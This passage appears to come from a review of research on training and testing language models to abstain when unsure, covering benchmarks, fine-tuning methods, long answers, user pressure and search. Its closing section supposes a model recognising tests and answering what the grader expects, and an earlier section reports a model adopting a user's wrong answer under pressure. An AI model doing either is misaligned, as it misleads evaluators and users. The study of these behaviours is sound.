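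With four thresholds, coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose. The share of questions on which the model abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. The model also beat always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. But it failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rules for the neighbouring trained thresholds. They never did. The test is demanding, because a model could follow the stated threshold and still fail by estimating its chances of being correct differently from the training rule. The four-threshold result comes from a single run with 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not be due to the extra thresholds alone.

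Training at two thresholds worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, its score rose from −0.05 to 0.09, again in one run. At the 0.9 threshold, the target was an answer rather than an abstention for 29% of Qwen's training questions, so its training included many more examples of answering under a strict rule.

Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the threshold. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the coverage of the two-threshold OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94% across three training runs, and the four-threshold version rose to 93%. The original model answered 97% of questions when given the same line, so a request for brevity had removed nearly all the effect of the training. When the prompt stated penalties of 1, 3 or 4 points instead of a threshold, the two-threshold version answered 32–42%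 of the questions, and this share did not fall as the penalty rose.

The model may have had a real tendency to abstain that the request for brevity suppressed. But users often ask for short replies, and a tendency suppressed by such requests does little to protect them from unreliable answers. A tester who used only the wording from training would have reported that the model was extremely cautious.

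### Labels from another model

If training teaches a model to abstain based on its own knowledge, labels based on its own confidence should work better than labels based on another model's. Moon tested this by training a control that used another model's confidence to select which questions to answer, while keeping the number to answer at each threshold the same. On OLMo 3, labels based on the model's own confidence worked no better, which supports the earlier conclusion that it had learned which questions are generally difficult.

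The control is less informative if the two models know mostly the same facts, because their labels will then largely agree. Qwen2.5-7B still chose which questions to answer better with its own labels than with the other model's, by about 0.02 points per question, so it seems to have also learned something about its own knowledge.

### One problem and ten updates

Much less training can have a large effect when the model already has the signal it needs to decide whether to abstain. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on one arithmetic problem, about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, that left out the initial rate. They used two copies of each model. The copy being trained saw only the problem, while the other, which stayed fixed, was also instructed to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. At each step, the first copy wrote 32 replies,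 and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. After ten updates, they tested the trained copy without the instruction on 404 unanswerable and 340 solvable problems.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Right, solvable | Abstained, solvable | Wrong or unfinished, solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 47% | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the instruction | 75% | 90% | 1% | 9% |
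| Qwen3-4B, trained | 86% | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 48% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the instruction | 79% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86% | 89% | 3% | 8% |

For Qwen3-4B, these figures amount to about 158 more correct abstentions and 12 fewer correct answers. The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science, so the model hadn't just learned to abstain on arithmetic. When Li and Gu trained it on a version of the same problem that included the missing rate, abstention on unanswerable problems didn't improve.

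Qwen3-4B could apparently detect missing information before this training. Its reasoning mentioned the gap on nearly four in five unanswerable problems, but in 43% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. Training reduced this share to 4.5%. A classifier fitted to the original model's activations separated solvable from unanswerable problems equally well in the trained model, which suggests that training changed how the model used the signal rather than the signal itself. Reasoning training had weakened abstention in AbstentionBench, and these results suggest that a little further training can restore much of it.

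But the last column of the table hardly changed. The trained models withheld answers to problems with missing information, but they did not withhold more of their wrong answers to solvable problems. The 86% could therefore mislead someone who wants a model to stop inventing birthdays.

The method needs a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain. It worked less well on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the instruction alone did better. Some training problems had almost no effect. Li and Gu also found that longer training made models abstain more on hard but answerable science questions.

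### Whether a trained habit is enough

Abstention that was trained into a model can still reflect a real disposition rather than a performance, just as glass toughened in a factory is still tough. A disposition depends on what the model would do, whatever produced it. If a trained model withholds its unreliable answers across wordings, topics and stakes, it has the disposition that users want.

This reply is sound, but it makes the choice of test more important. Training directly rewards good behaviour in one format, so a model could score well in that format even if it had only learned to react to a particular phrase. Informative tests change what the training held fixed. Terven and colleagues' trained models failed one such test, NQ-Open, a set of questions the models hadn't been trained on. All four versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

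Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can carry over. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes, then moves the model towards the copies that score best. Each copy answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. If it says it knows, it earns 2 points for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it says it doesn't know, it earns 1 point either way. A copy therefore can't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose and saying it doesn't know.

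The training never included a prompt that allowed "I don't know" as a reply. When Park and colleagues used such a prompt after training, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5 3B made the appropriate choice rose from 60% to 78%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved less, from 60% to 67%. The researchers also report gains on other question sets and in other languages.

In a further test, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts from invented stories, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. The model's ability to tell which of the invented facts it knew rose from a d′ of 0.20 to 0.65. That is still modest, and the model may partly have been recognizing questions it had seen, since it had studied only half of them.

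ESMA changed the wording and the topic but not the penalty for an error, which Li and Gu also kept fixed. Moon varied the threshold, but the behavior that tracked it most closely disappeared when the prompt asked for a short reply.

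## From short test questions to real use

Most of the results so far come from short questions with a single agreed answer. Ordinary requests may leave out a detail, include a picture, require a page of text or follow a long conversation, and users rarely say how serious an error would be. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested abstention in these settings. They used different models and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but some problems recur across the studies.

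### Medical questions with missing details

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (EACL 2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a private set of clinical cases. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove details needed for the answer, and in some versions they added an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which lists enough options to include the right one at least 90% of the time, so a longer list means more uncertainty. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists more than removing the details did, which may be partly because the new option can itself appear on the list.

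Human annotators judged that the model should have abstained on 77.55% of the altered questions they reviewed. It abstained on 13.16% of those questions. Its abstentions were warranted 71.43% of the time, compared with about 78% if it had abstained at random. Machcha and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the 71.43% figure that the model rarely abstained unnecessarily.

The three percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would then have abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11 (18%). The sample is too small to show that the model abstained more often on questions it should have answered, but there is no evidence that it abstained more often when it should have.

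### Images and documents

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions about pictures and long documents so that nobody could answer them reliably. They tested three models with an ordinary prompt and one that warned of consequences for wrong answers. The table shows how often each model abstained on the document questions. The figures for answerable questions are derived from the published rates.

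| Model | Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable, warning | Answerable, ordinary prompt | Answerable, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 71% | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 54% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4% | 38% | 1% | 7% |

The warning increased abstention mostly when the document lacked the answer. These models could therefore often detect that the answer was missing, but they seldom abstained in such cases under the ordinary prompt.

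The models detected some kinds of alteration more often than others. Claude tended to answer if the input still looked usable. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 79% of the picture questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information, but on only 26% of those where part of the picture was masked or cropped. For documents, it abstained 86% of the time when the evidence was missing and 38% when the researchers had added a contradiction.

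Madhusudhan and colleagues also had a second copy of the model check each answer and override it if the evidence seemed too weak. With the warning, the checker raised Claude's abstention on unanswerable document questions from 71% to 94%, but the published rates imply that it also abstained on about 45% of the answerable ones. The checker made the system abstain much more often but no better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, since its d′ was about 1.9 without the checker and 1.7 with it.

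### Robots and their surroundings

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for household robots. Before building it, the researchers asked 50 people to write questions about homes they had seen on video. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% left out information the robot would need, such as which of several cabinets the person meant. Unanswerable questions therefore do not come only from benchmark designers.

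The test has 1,636 questions that call for abstention and 1,636 that don't. Of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, abstaining on 43% of the questions that call for it, compared with 91% for people. GPT-5 abstained on 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. When a question could refer to several objects, Gemini abstained 4% of the time and people 89%.

Fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-VL 7B which wordings usually called for abstention. It raised the model's rate of warranted abstention from 27% to 83%, but the rate was also 83% when Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, and a simple word-based classifier with no access to the images reached 85%. "What is on the white cabinet?" can be answered in a room with one white cabinet but not in a room with two, so a better test would ask the same question in both rooms.

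Prompting the original model to abstain raised warranted abstention from 29% to 76%, but the published precision implies that needless abstention also rose, from about 9% to 58%.

### Agents that hand back a task

An agent that can't do a task may need to explain why, so that another system can ask for the missing information or send the task elsewhere. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to do this for a shopping platform's business assistant. A coordinating model passes each merchant's request to an agent, which either carries it out or returns a reason for abstaining. The agent may abstain because the request is ambiguous, lacks information, needs a function the agent doesn't have, or belongs to a different agent.

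In one example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original agent searched for customer tags such as "male", and the assistant reported that no such customers existed. The trained agent replied that it had no filters for gender or age.

A prompt that listed the reasons for abstaining raised the share of correct responses only from 68.5% to 70.5%, while training raised it to 78.9%. Xie and colleagues then had experts judge 2,000 real requests from June 2026. The experts rated 84% of the trained system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing system. The trained agents abstained on 70% of the requests where they should have, and 93% of their abstentions were warranted.

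These figures and the published accuracy imply that about a fifth of the requests called for abstention. Agents abstaining at random would have been right to do so only about 20% of the time, so the 93% is strong evidence that these agents could tell which requests called for abstention.

Nearly all the improvement came from the agent that selects groups of customers, which received many requests it couldn't carry out. The other agent answers questions about sales and other business figures, and fewer than 2% of its requests called for abstention. About a quarter of its valid outputs were wrong both before and after training. As in Li and Gu's experiment on a single arithmetic problem, learning to recognize impossible requests didn't reduce errors on possible ones.

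### Long answers

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and withholding the whole reply would discard the reliable ones too. A model can instead leave out a doubtful claim, hedge it or make it less specific.

In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether caution carries over from short answers to long ones. They asked ten models, all from before 2025, for the same facts in separate short questions and in one long answer, and told the models to express uncertainty where they were unsure. They counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all five short attempts. No model expressed doubt about more than 6% of unknown facts in either format.

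They then trained Llama 3 8B to express doubt, using only short answers or only long ones.

| Training | Doubt about unknown facts, short | Doubt about unknown facts, long | Known facts right, short | Known facts right, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 89% | 82% |
| Short answers | 39% | 13% | 80% | 74% |
| Long answers | 71% | 41% | 61% | 58% |

After training on short answers, the model expressed doubt about unknown facts only a third as often in long answers as in short ones. A tester who used only short questions would have overestimated its caution in longer text. Training on long answers carried over better, but the model then gave far fewer of the facts it knew. Some of this loss may be reasonable, because a fact counted as known even if the model got it right only once in five attempts.

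Scoring a long answer requires a decision about how to treat omissions. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used a score that combines P, the share of claims that evidence supports, with R, the number of supported claims divided by the number expected and capped at 1:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a reply makes 20 claims, the expected number, and 14 are correct. Its score is 0.70. If the model removes five wrong claims and one right one, the score rises to about 0.76. If the model abstains entirely, it scores 0, the same as if every claim were wrong.

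On this scale of 0 to 100, training Qwen3-8B to abstain lowered its average from 65.6 to 30.2. Much of that drop could be because abstentions earned no credit. Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and then write its answer mainly from the reliable ones. This raised the average to 70.6.

Withholding individual claims can still remove a lot of text. In one experiment in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), a method used feedback to learn which claims to withhold. It kept the error rate of GPT-5.4-nano's remaining claims below 30%, but retained only 31.8% of the claims.

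*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method that keeps more of a reply's content by making doubtful claims vaguer. The method splits the reply into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes increasingly general versions, such as a full birth date, then the month and year, then only the year. The method keeps the most specific version above a confidence threshold and drops the claim if no version is above it.

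Coverage here is the share of the original information that remains, so a vague claim counts for less than a precise one. Across five models and two sets of questions, making doubtful claims vaguer produced a better risk-coverage curve than deleting them, with an area under the curve up to 36% lower.

Hedging keeps the claim but tells the reader that it may be wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures whether the wording matches the model's own confidence. For a reply of N sentences, the score is

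1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|,

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. If a model states one sentence with a decisiveness of 1.0 but has a confidence of 0.5, and another with 0.7 and 0.6, the reply scores 0.7. A model that is fully confident in a popular myth and states it flatly scores 1, so this test cannot replace checking the facts.

### Pressure from users

A user who insists on a wrong answer can make a model give up a correct one. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open models the questions each had previously answered wrongly from memory, this time supplying documents that contained the right answer. In one version, the user claimed to be certain of the model's earlier wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

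Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, and it gave the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 95% to 82%, but the model gave the user's answer only 5% of the time, and its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8%. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 each lost less than 4 points of accuracy.

Some of gpt-oss's extra abstentions may not be a response to pressure. The user asked for confirmation, and a reply that declined to confirm the claim could be graded as an abstention.

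A model's own earlier statement can also make it less likely to abstain. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the documents did not contain the answer. Pagadala and colleagues then placed the model's wrong answer earlier in the conversation, as if it had just said it. Gemma then abstained on only 190 of those questions and repeated the wrong answer on 160. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would not detect this effect.

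Users may also press a model to answer after it abstains, which could help if it was withholding right answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of a set of answerable logic problems right when it had no "Unknown" option. With that option, it abstained on 69.4%. These shares add up to 131%, so on at least 31% of the problems, it abstained with the option but answered correctly without it. Some of those right answers may have been guesses.

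### Looking it up

With a search tool, a model can look for the answer instead of giving one from memory or abstaining. Let p be its chance of being right from memory, s its chance after searching, k the cost of the search in points and L the error penalty. If it always answers after searching, then searching beats answering from memory when

p < s − k / (1 + L),

and beats abstaining when

s > (L + k) / (1 + L).

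Suppose L = 3, each search deducts 0.1 points, and the model would be right 90% of the time after searching. The model should then search unless it is at least 87.5% sure of its answer. If it couldn't search, it should answer when it is more than 75% sure. Searching helps even more if the model can abstain when it finds nothing useful.

Search results also change how often models abstain. The table shows abstention rates in the test by Pagadala and colleagues. The models had answered all of these questions wrongly from memory, so abstaining was the better response when they had no documents or only unhelpful ones.

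| Model | No documents | Documents without the answer | Documents with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 58% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2% | 42% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 32% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Gemma and Qwen abstained far more often with unhelpful documents than with none. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because every prompt without documents included the model's earlier wrong answer. But Gemma still abstained about 53% of the time when prompts included both that answer and unhelpful documents. These two models seem to detect missing information much more readily in a text than in their own knowledge. A good abstention score with search results is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave without them.

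When Nemotron and Qwen3.5 had to search for themselves, Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of the first search results, but the models opened a source with the decisive passage in fewer than half of the runs. Even when the researchers supplied the passage at the start, in 19 of 51 runs Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. These runs, like cut-off replies, shouldn't count as abstentions.

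### Behaviour outside the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way outside the test. But a model may recognize a test from its format, and an open rubric makes it explicit that the reply will be scored.

A model may also consider how a reply will affect the model itself. For example, if it gave the answer it thought the grader expected instead of the one it believed was right, its reply would not show what it believed.

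Such behaviour could bias an abstention test's score in either direction. A model might abstain more than usual if it predicts that caution will earn credit, or guess more if it predicts ordinary accuracy scoring.

A tester can include unannounced test questions in ordinary-looking conversations and compare how often the model abstains on them and on similar questions in the usual test format. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the tester would need about 290 questions in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the test, because a single added line can change how often a model abstains, so the tester should try several wordings in both formats.

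Researchers can also grade a sample of real use, as Xie and colleagues did with their 2,000 requests. This avoids artificial questions, but experts have to judge each reply because real requests have no answer key.
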